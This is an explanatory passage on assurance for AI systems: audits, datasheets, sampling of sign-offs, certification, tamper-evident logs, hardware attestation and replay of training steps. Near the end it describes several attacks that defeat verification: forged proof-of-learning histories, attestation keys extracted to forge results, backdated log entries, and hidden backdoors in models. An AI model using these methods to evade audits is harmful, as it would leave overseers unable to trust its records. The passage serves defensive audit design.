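Raji and colleagues, most of whom were at Google, designed an internal audit that uses records in all of these ways. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit alongside the developers before launch. The paper illustrates the process with two imaginary client projects: photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool to help screen reports of child abuse.

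The audit begins with scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's principles it must satisfy. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment with input from people of different backgrounds, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. At this point, the worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer. For the screening tool, one kind of error could break up a family and another could leave a child in danger.

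The auditors next map the system. They work out who built each part and how the parts fit together, review the system's history, and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because it could exclude autistic people or people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

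In the third step, artifact collection, auditors gather documents such as datasheets and model cards. They use a checklist to see which ones are missing, and can write those themselves or require the developers to do so. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, so the auditors have reason to wonder how well the booth will work for older customers.

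In the testing step, the auditors try to make the system fail, prioritizing the most serious items on their list. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The smile detector works less well for some groups that are scarce in the training data.

In the last step, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. They put all the documents in a "design history file", another idea from medical devices, so that others can later reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth can go ahead once the developers have retrained it on more varied faces and the company has added a screen asking customers for permission. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

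The order of the steps makes sense because the auditors learn what to test from the documents and interviews. An auditor with only the finished smile detector might never think to try it on older faces. But both projects are invented, so they illustrate how the audit should work without showing that it does. Raji and colleagues cite commercial aviation's safety record, about one accident for every two million flights, as evidence for careful auditing in general. Airlines also have outside regulators, however. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that internal audits are only one part of a larger system of checks. They also leave open how equal a system's performance across groups has to be before the auditors should accept it.

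### Whether documentation changes what engineers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets in an experiment with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. All of them received the same assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The participants also received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

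The participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning their approach. Boyd did not mention ethics until the end of the interview that followed. Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. All but one of the others raised an issue during the interview, some only when Boyd asked directly. The one who never did had been given the datasheet but had not read it. Engineers without a datasheet could therefore see the problems, but fewer of them did so unprompted.

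The result is encouraging but weak. With groups this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 22% of the time even if datasheets made no difference (Fisher's exact test). The datasheet also explicitly stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them had not necessarily consented, two facts a real datasheet might omit. The participants only read a datasheet, so the experiment cannot show whether writing one makes an author think more carefully about the data.

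Boyd's transcripts help to show how engineers read the datasheet. One engineer skimmed most of it, saying "don't care" several times, until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already aired some of the concerns. This engineer still went on to read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

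Participants who noticed a problem did not always know how to solve it. Those who wanted a better mix of faces disagreed about what the mix should match. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, some the US population, and one the population of criminals. Another participant planned to darken the skin in the existing photographs.

The form of a document may matter as well as its content. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes model and data cards, cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards better helped users understand how a model behaves.

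### The time it takes

Engineers often object that paperwork takes time away from building and testing. Raji and colleagues largely agree that it takes time. They describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but argue that slowing down is worthwhile when the stakes are high. They also allow for a lighter audit where a full one would be excessive.

Few measured figures exist for the costs and benefits of these records, so a firm can at best work out how often a record would have to help to justify its cost. If a model info sheet takes £1,000 of an analyst's time and an undetected leak costs the bank £100,000 in extra defaults, the sheet pays for itself if it prevents one leak in every 100 models. The civil war papers suggest that leaks can be much more common than that, but academic researchers wrote those papers, and a bank's analysts may be better or worse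 at avoiding leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more modestly that reviewers often lack the time to reproduce results, and that reading the sheet's 21 answers is a quicker way to find out where to look.

Ostmann and Dorobantu note that automatic audit trails make some process information easier to record and verify. These trails suit fault tracing because a computer can log dates and version numbers at least as reliably as a person can. Researchers are also trying to automate the writing of documents, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a large language model to write model cards. Later users could still find warnings in a generated card, and colleagues could still challenge its contents. But if software had completed the bank's datasheet, the analyst might never have counted the 9,000 deleted records. The bank would do better to automate the dates, versions and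 totals, and leave the analyst to explain the choices.

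## How records become assurance: claims, evidence and an auditor's opinion

The analyst who restored the bank's 9,000 deleted records saw both the problem and the fix. A director who reads the datasheet a year later has only the analyst's word for both. The director can ask someone independent to check, but that person's report is useful only if the director knows what they checked, against what standard, and how thoroughly.

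ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants, sets out how to give assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Its UK edition is the Financial Reporting Council's *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2020). Its examples include sustainability reports, legal compliance and value for money, so it can be applied to an AI system without much difficulty.

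### The parts of an assurance engagement

An assurance engagement is the work of examining a claim and reporting on it. It involves at least three parties. One is responsible for the subject, another examines it, and a third person or group needs the result. The table shows how the parts might look if the bank wanted assurance about changes to its models.

| Part | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
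| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the subject | Management |
| Assessor | Whoever gathers the evidence and reaches a conclusion | An outside audit firm |
| Intended users | The people who will rely on the conclusion | The board and the regulator |
| Subject | The thing under examination | The bank's control over model changes |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | A manager outside the development team approves each change in writing before it goes live |
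| Claim | The result of applying the criteria to the subject | Management's statement that the control worked throughout the year |
| Evidence | The information behind the assessor's conclusion | Change records, signed approvals, interviews |
| Opinion | The assessor's written conclusion | A signed report to the board |

An assessor's conclusion depends heavily on the criteria. Without the criterion in the table, one assessor might accept an email that a developer's teammate sent a week after the change, and another might reject it. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users.

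Two sets of criteria can meet these conditions and still give different results. The Financial Reporting Council gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases. Choosing a criterion for fair lending is at least as difficult. A bank could compare approval rates for all men and women who apply, or only for those who would repay. If the women who apply have lower incomes on average, the bank might pass the second test and fail the first. Both tests have serious defenders, but a bank that chose between them after seeing both results would not be choosing neutrally.

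There are no agreed criteria for whether an AI system is "trustworthy". An assessor can still examine the parts of the subject that have suitable criteria, but may have to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. It is therefore much easier to get assurance that managers approved changes to a system than that the system deserves trust. Criteria also influence what firms do, because a bank that expects an assessor to look for written approvals will start to record them. The accounting scholar Michael Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies his remark to AI and reports that developers often see documentation as optional, so an assessor may find little to examine.

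### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the control worked in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light suggesting that the control had failed.

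For limited assurance, the assessor at the bank might interview the head of development and compare the number of changes with the number of approvals. If the bank recorded 1,000 of each, the assessor might stop there. But the totals would also match if one change had two approvals and another had none. To give reasonable assurance, the assessor would probably also select individual changes and look for each one's approval.

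Limited assurance ranges from just enough to make a noticeable difference to users' confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The assessor therefore has to summarise the work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. A director comparing two suppliers that both have "limited assurance" would need to read these summaries, because one assessor may have done far more work than the other.

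Even reasonable assurance leaves some doubt, because assessors test only some items, controls have weaknesses, and much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. Assessors can calculate a confidence level for a single test, but they don't normally put a number on the overall level of assurance because the opinion also depends on interviews, documents and judgement.

An assessor who cannot give a clean opinion has three alternatives. If the control worked everywhere except in the team responsible for the payslip reader, the assessor can give a qualified opinion that names the exception. If unapproved changes were common throughout the bank, the assessor will give an adverse opinion. If the bank has lost most of the approval records, the assessor may have to disclaim an opinion, which means declining to reach a conclusion, even if managers carefully approved every change.

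### Good design and a year of operation

A bank can write a sensible rule and then ignore it for most of the year. ISAE 3402, a more specialised standard, addresses this risk. It covers companies that provide services such as payroll processing, whose controls affect their clients' financial statements. Applying it to AI is therefore a close analogy.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), which reproduces ISAE 3402, describes two types of report. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, often a year.

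To judge a control's design, the auditor identifies what could go wrong and considers whether the control would prevent it if everyone followed the rule. Suppose the bank requires approval for its own developers' changes but not for suppliers' updates. The update that made the payslip reader misread weekly pay would then have gone live without approval, even if everyone at the bank had followed the rule.

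To judge how the control operated, the auditor tests whether people applied it consistently and had the competence and authority to do so. Asking them is not enough, so the auditor also has to use other methods, such as inspecting records. Good results from last year don't justify less testing this year. A type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, so the bank can judge whether the tests were thorough. A type 1 report dated 31 December would not cover how the control worked in March.

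Both types can be useful when a supplier built the system, but the bank has to check what they leave out. The supplier of the payslip reader may have adapted another developer's model. The supplier's auditor can either examine that developer's controls or "carve out" those controls. If they are carved out, the report describes what the developer does but gives no assurance about how well it does it. The supplier may also assume that its customers have controls of their own. For example, it may expect the bank to check by hand any payslip that the software marks as unclear. If the bank doesn't, a clean report on the supplier gives it little protection.

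### What 59 sign-offs can show

Suppose the bank made 1,000 changes to its models last year and its rules required a sign-off for each. The auditor draws 59 changes at random and finds a sign-off for all of them. Some of the other 941 could still lack one, so the auditor calculates how likely this result would be if the control had often failed.

If 5% of all changes lacked a sign-off, each draw would have a 95% chance of finding one. The chance of finding 59 in a row would be:

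0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

That chance is just under 5%, and it would be lower if more than 5% of sign-offs were missing. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes lack a sign-off. With 58 draws the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that is large enough. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If a control had a failure rate of 5% or more, an auditor using this method would wrongly pass it less than one time in 20.

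If fewer than 5% of 1,000 changes lacked a sign-off, that could mean 49 unapproved changes. Whether that matters depends on which changes they were. Forty-nine unapproved spelling corrections on a screen might do the bank little harm, but one unapproved update to the payslip reader could lead it to wrongly refuse hundreds of people.

Now suppose that one of the 59 sign-offs is missing. The auditor looks for the failure rate, p, at which the chance of finding no more than one missing sign-off falls to 5%:

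(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05

The first term is the chance of finding none missing, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The solution is about 0.078, so the auditor can say only that fewer than about 7.8% of changes lack a sign-off. If the auditor set a limit of 5% beforehand, the control has not passed.

Published guidance gives nearly the same figures. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, includes an example in which an auditor will tolerate a 5% failure rate. The auditor may accept a sample of 60 items if it has no failures and reject it if it has two or more. The example doesn't cover exactly one failure, but McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from a guide for American auditors, does. For 60 items, the table puts the upper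 limit on the failure rate at 4.9% with no failures and 7.7% with one.

The auditor could then take a bigger sample. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at six large international accounting firms. Two said their auditors can double the sample and accept the control if they find no more failures. This only slightly raises the chance of passing a control that fails 5% of the time, from 4.8% to about 5.6%. Another firm usually doesn't extend the sample, because it expects to find more failures. That expectation is reasonable. If the true failure rate were one in 59, a second sample of 59 would have a 64% chance of containing at least one more.

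Christensen and colleagues also found that the firms' usual settings lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 gives 90% confidence that fewer than 10% of items fail. A control that failed 8% of the time would pass the 22-item test about one time in six, but the 59-item test less than one time in 100. "We tested a sample" can therefore mean quite different things, although a firm with a small sample may also be relying on other tests.

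The calculation depends on the auditor drawing the changes at random from the whole year, fixing the sample size in advance, and counting a change as a failure if its file is missing. Five of the six firms allow "haphazard" selection, in which auditors pick items without a system or random numbers, but there is some evidence that people find it hard to do this without bias.

The list of changes has to be complete, because an auditor cannot select a change for the sample if nobody logged it. The PCAOB makes the same point about accounts, where sampling the recorded items will not reveal the omitted ones. To check for missing changes, the auditor needs a separate source, such as the software's own history of which version was running each day. The calculation also assumes that every signature is genuine, and even a genuine signature does not show that the manager read anything before signing.

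Finally, the formula assumes that the bank made many more changes than the auditor sampled. With 1,000 changes, the error is small and makes the result slightly too cautious. If the bank had made only 80 changes, a sample of 42 with no missing sign-offs would be enough for the same conclusion.

Sampling is also less useful for automated controls. If the bank's software blocks the release of any unapproved change, the auditor would learn more by trying to release one and finding out who can turn the block off.

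### An assurance case for fairness

A sample of sign-offs supports one narrow claim, but a broader claim such as "the loan-eligibility system treats women fairly" needs several kinds of evidence, and an outsider needs to see how they fit together. An assurance case is a structured argument that shows this, with a main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence for each. Engineers have long used such arguments for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, where a regulator may want the operator to show that it followed the rules and also explain why the system is safe.

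The bank first has to make its claim precise. It might say that, among applicants who would repay a loan, the share of women approved last year was no more than five percentage points below the share of men. It then divides the claim into three parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model passed a fairness test before launch | Among 19,000 past borrowers who repaid, the model would have approved 74% of the men and 71% of the women |
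| The model in use all year was the one that passed, or a version that passed the same test | Change records, with a repeat of the fairness test attached to each sign-off; 59 sampled sign-offs with none missing |
| Loan officers did not reintroduce a gap when they overruled the model | A log showing that officers reversed 2% of the model's approvals for men and 2% for women |

The first piece of evidence is strong but limited. If half of the 19,000 borrowers were women, chance could make the measured gap of three points wrong by about 1.3 points in either direction, which still leaves it below five. The second is weaker, because the sample doesn't rule out some changes made without a sign-off, and one of them could have altered the model's treatment of women. The bank could deal with this by running the fairness test at the end of each month on the version in use.

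A more serious objection is that the test left out creditworthy women whom the bank had refused in the past, perhaps because its loan officers used to demand longer credit histories from women than from men. If these women make up half of all the creditworthy women who apply, and the model approves only 50% of them, the true approval rate for creditworthy women is:

(71% + 50%) / 2 = 60.5%

The gap is then 13.5 points, and the main claim is false even though every figure in the table is correct. The bank does not know whether this happened, but as long as it might have, the evidence does not support the claim. To answer the objection, the bank could find out from credit reference agencies how the women it refused repaid loans from other lenders. It could also lend to a small random group of applicants whom the model would refuse, and accept some losses in return for better evidence.

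An auditor who only confirmed the figures in the table would have missed this. Writing out the argument lets a critic see that the first sub-claim is about past borrowers, while the main claim is about applicants. But the bank's own staff will probably write the case, and they have little reason to look for an objection that defeats it. An assessor should therefore look for such objections as well as check the evidence.

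### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Assurance can also come as a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. To meet the standard, the bank would have to set objectives, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, give staff clear responsibilities, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

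The standard also has an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The bank would decide which it needs and explain any omissions in a document called a statement of applicability.

ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates, usually after a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the bank's documents and readiness, then examine whether staff follow the system in practice. The bank must fix major failures before it gets the certificate, but for minor ones an acceptable plan is enough. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

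The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. The bank could obtain one for "the development of credit-scoring models" while leaving the payslip reader out, so a director should read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability. The certificate does not mean that any model is accurate or fair. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no maximum gap between men and women, and the bank sets its own objectives. The general rules for certification bodies forbid clients to put the certification mark on a product, because customers might think the certificate covers the product itself.

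The certificate also contains less information than a type 2 report would. Auditors take samples for both, but the certificate does not list what they tested or what they found. A director who wanted those details would have to ask the bank for the audit report.

### A pilot of third-party assurance for AI

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* classes ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations mainly use internally, and argues that outside assessors need their own method. This understates the role of outsiders in certification, but a certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the paper's method grades a particular AI system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the method from four components: a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a grading scheme called a maturity matrix, and a template for the final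 report.

The paper distinguishes an "audit", which looks mainly at the outcomes of a finished system and tends to be punitive, from "assurance", which also covers the process, continues throughout development and aims to help. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, an audit of financial statements is a kind of assurance engagement. Verma and colleagues define an audit broadly enough to include processes, and Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" for work done before launch to improve the system. Because the term has several meanings, a director who receives an "AI audit" should check what the auditor examined.

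The maturity matrix covers 41 topics, from the reasons for using AI to the handling of harm after launch. For most topics, the assessor gives separate grades for process and outcomes, each on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". For monitoring, the process grade depends on how well the team planned it, and the outcome grade on whether a working system exists and people use it. If the bank had a detailed plan for quarterly checks that nobody carried out, it would score well on process and badly on outcomes. Accountants make a similar distinction between design and operation.

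The assessor gives each group of stages a rating from 1 to 4, and the lowest becomes the rating for the whole system. A single "Lagging" grade brings the overall rating down to 2, which means the system falls short of basic industry expectations. This rule stops a bank from making up for poor testing with excellent paperwork. It also means a bank with one bad grade, perhaps for data sharing, gets the same overall rating as a bank with dozens. Users can tell them apart because the report template includes every grade.

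Some of the criteria need more work. As written, the row on whether the final tests took account of stakeholders' input gives the top grade to a team that incorporated none of it. This must be a drafting error, since the matching row for deployment is correct, but an assessor who followed the text would get the grade backwards.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. They interviewed four employees there. The second was a system to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there.

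The interviews revealed serious problems. The firm had built the labelling tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen using AI, with little evidence that the project was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a future user wanted to know how the system would affect people who needed housing but had no way to find out.

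Staff turnover made both systems harder to assess. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one interviewee's memory of the early stages was "a little messy". Records from the time would have helped, but the researchers did not obtain the data, test results or documentation for either system. As a result, the pilots tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. The method's lowest rating applies when the assessor has inadequate access, and on a strict reading both pilots would have received it.

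The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, after briefly presenting the method to them. Most thought it sound and expected it to be usable. One said several times that it was too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three worried that assessors might make mistakes, for instance because they differed in skill or judgement. Two wanted a continuing partnership between the assessors and the organisation. That could help the organisation improve, but under ISAE 3000, reviewing one's own work is a threat to independence. An assessor who had advised the bank on its monitoring would later have to grade the results of that advice.

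The paper describes its evidence as exploratory. It reports that the method can uncover real problems, but does not claim to have shown that the method improves systems or that a better process causes better outcomes. Even the finding that it uncovers problems needs some caution, because the researchers used interviews from the first pilot to design the maturity matrix and then applied it to the same system. They also had no comparison group to show whether a few ordinary conversations would have revealed as much. They found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the work, alongside the US government's standards institute.

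The experts were most doubtful that firms would agree to such an assessment. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The researchers accept that firms currently have little incentive to volunteer. They recommend that an organisation that can afford only one assessment have it while the project is still an idea, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

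## How to check that the records are true

The auditor who found all 59 sign-offs had to assume that they were genuine. A manager could have signed some of them the week before the auditor arrived, and the files might have looked the same. A record supports assurance only if it is accurate, complete and made at the time of the work. In the record of the bank's bias test, an analyst might have mistyped the approval rate for women, left out an earlier test that the model failed, or put a pre-launch date on a test run after a customer complained.

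Checks on records range from asking a manager to sign a statement to repeating part of a model's training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits of leading AI developers on four levels, based on how far the auditors have to rely on the company's word. It places the best current practice on the lowest level. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

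### Declarations and cross-checks

The weakest check is a signed declaration. For example, the bank's head of development might sign a statement that analysts tested the model for bias before launch. The signature identifies who made the claim and gives that person a reason to be careful, since they may have to answer for a false statement. But it adds no evidence about the test, and an honest signer who relied on a colleague's word may be mistaken.

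An auditor can do better by comparing the document with sources its author did not produce. A test on 20,000 loans leaves traces, such as computing time, file dates and emails about the result. The auditor can ask the analyst what was surprising about the results, ask a colleague the same question, and look for the test in the computing logs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews, governance records and data on how a company allocates its computing power, which would allow such comparisons.

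*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version the customer used and who approved it, investigators have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Scattered records slow down the investigation, but they also make forgery harder, because a forger would have to alter every source consistently.

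Agreement between sources means little if they are not independent. An analyst who rereads the test report just before the interview will probably repeat what is in it. An administrator who can edit both the report and the computing logs can make them match.

### A log that exposes later edits

Developers can delete, edit or regenerate an ordinary log after training and leave no sign of it, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out. A hash-chained log makes such changes visible because every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always produce the same hash, changing a single character produces a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash.

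Here are three entries for version 4 of the bank's scoring model. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Date and event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 February: analysts finish training version 4 | START | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10 February: the chief risk officer approves version 4 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 12 February: version 4 goes live | b94a | 2f60 |

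When the analysts finish training, the logging software calculates the hash 7c1e from the date, the event and the word START. A week later, it combines the approval with 7c1e to get b94a, and then the launch with b94a to get 2f60. An auditor can check the log by repeating these calculations from the first entry and comparing the results with the stored hashes. At the end of February, the bank sends the latest hash, 2f60, to its outside auditor.

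In June, a regulator asks whether the bank tested version 4 for bias before approving it. The bank did not, so an employee runs the test now and tries to backdate the log entry to 6 February.

If the employee adds the test at the end of the log, the entry's position shows that it was added after the launch, whatever its date. The employee therefore inserts it between entries 1 and 2. The new entry contains 7c1e, the hash of entry 1, and has its own hash, e35d. But entry 2 still contains 7c1e where it should now contain e35d, so the auditor's check would fail there. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash from b94a to 51c8, which no longer matches the value in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash from 2f60 to 90ab.

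The forged log is now consistent, so the auditor would find nothing wrong by recalculating its hashes. The auditor detects the forgery by comparing the launch entry's hash, 90ab, with the 2f60 that the bank sent in February. A firm that controls its whole log can always rebuild it, so the outside copy is essential. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* puts this copy on a blockchain, but *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) treats a signed internal log as enough, with periodic deposits at an outside service if appropriate. If the bank deposits a hash once a month, an employee has up to a month to rewrite new entries undetected.

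The method adds little processing time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per event for a similar log, and the verification software caught every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials. As Nakrani notes, the design of a hash chain implies this detection rate, so the trials mainly show that the software works as intended.

An intact chain with an outside copy proves that nobody has changed the entries or their order since the deposit, but not that the entries were true. If an employee had written "bias test passed" on 6 February without running a test, the chain would still have been intact.

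### Signatures on data and models

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. The signer's software combines the key with the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the supplier of the payslip reader signs each release, the bank can confirm it has installed the same file an auditor tested. If the chief risk officer signs an approval in the log, they can't easily deny it later.

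A signature on a file shows that somebody used the signing key, but not that the file's contents are true. Signing can also make analysts less candid, since they may not want to put their names to bad results. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* allows people to sign under pseudonyms because of the risks of coercion and loss of privacy.

An attacker might also change a model's file after it is checked but before it is used. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes preventing this by checking and running the model inside the same protected hardware. Even then, a supplier's signature on the finished payslip reader would not show which data went into it.

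### Hardware that attests what it ran

Secure hardware can provide evidence about the data. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, an isolated area the machine's own operating system cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works there. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes extending this to training by having another key sign any data or code the machine loads later.

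*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The system hashes the model and data used in a task, and its result, and the hardware signs the hashes together with the name of the task. If a trusted body held the hash of a licensed set of payslips, the bank could confirm that its supplier had fine-tuned the payslip reader on exactly that set, without seeing the payslips or the model.

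The table shows how much time the measurements added when the data were on disk.

| Task | Without measurements | With measurements | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a larger one | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
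| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |

The paper's percentages are lower, at 42.5% for the last row, because it divides the extra time by the total including hashing. The relative slowdown varied by task because hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless, while training on a record took 43 milliseconds and counting its contents took four. When the data fitted into protected memory, the system could hash them all at once, and training took only three seconds longer.

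These figures are encouraging for small jobs, but they don't include the overhead of secure mode, because the comparison machine was already running in it. They also come from a single H100, whereas developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which used secure hardware to prove which model had taken a safety test, predicted that a system with suitable chips would take about five times as long as normal.

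Attestation could also help people check individual decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what an outsider could check from an attested record, including whether the approved model was running, whether it evaluated the file that was submitted, and whether anyone altered the output afterwards. An applicant refused by a bank could use the same kind of record to check whether the bank's software had read the right payslip.

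Hardware attestation depends on a secret key inside the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such keys from Intel servers that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. To do this, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory, using second-hand parts that cost under $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was $170,000. With a stolen key they could forge attestations, and they passed Nvidia's checks while running a workload with no protection.

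Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the product's protections. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude them. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the operator responsible for the hardware's physical security may be the firm under investigation. A supplier could instead train its model in a data centre run by someone the bank trusts, and prove that it did so. However, physical security does not prevent every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

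### Re-running part of the training

An auditor who does not want to trust the developer's hardware can repeat some of the training. Training consists of many small steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the model's weights slightly. If the developer saves the weights at intervals, the auditor can start from one saved copy, repeat the next few steps with the same data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this as a way to prove that someone had done the work of training a model.

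An honest repeat may not produce exactly the same results, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours one at a time, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the fours together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so the original scheme accepted any result within a set tolerance.

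Forgers can exploit the tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these to work and found that another needed settings that an auditor would normally control. They then devised a simpler attack that needs less computation. The forger takes a finished model, picks a starting point, and invents a history that moves in tiny steps along a straight line from the starting point to the finished model. The forger also claims that the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, was almost zero.

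Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the weights in the fake history move by 0.002 between two saved copies. When the auditor repeats the steps, the weights hardly move. The two results differ by about 0.002, which is within the tolerance, so the fake passes. In tests on two image-recognition models, fakes of this kind passed even when the auditor checked every step. Fang and colleagues also defeated a version of the scheme in which the auditor checks only the largest steps, by carrying out five large steps properly in each pass through the data and faking the rest.

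A forged training history could hide which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that if two histories of the same model were both accepted, the model would appear both to have trained and not to have trained on the same data. For example, the bank's supplier might produce a history that omits payslips it had no right to use.

Newer schemes require a repeated step to match the record exactly, and the auditor chooses which steps to check only after the developer has committed to the records. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this in *ReplayAudit* on a language model with seven billion parameters. They planted three faults in a 100-step run: two false reports and a step in which the model skipped its update. A random audit of ten steps accepted the first seven it reached and rejected the eighth, where the developer's record showed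 an update size of zero and the repeat gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

Making the seven-billion-parameter model's training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13.4% for short texts and 49.9% for the longest. Almost all of the slowdown came from making the chip calculate in a fixed order. Recording and hashing the steps added less than 1%.

The auditor also has to check enough steps. If one step in 200 is false, a random choice of ten has a 5% chance of including it. If five are false, the auditor would have to choose 74 steps for a 90% chance of including at least one. To reach each chosen step, the auditor also repeats some neighbouring ones, which improves the odds. Xia and colleagues tried to save time by concentrating on steps with unusual figures. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the developer had changed the learning rate, but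 increased it by 38% where the developer had skipped updates. They also used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

Checking only a sample of training steps is a weak defence against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can plant with very few pieces of data. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to have outsiders check every step. Their company, Gensyn, released a small language model along with its training data, its code, a saved copy for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit, so many volunteers could together check the whole run. Until they do, outsiders have to trust Gensyn about the unchecked steps. This openness made training about five times slower than it would have been with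 optimised software on the same 48 chips.

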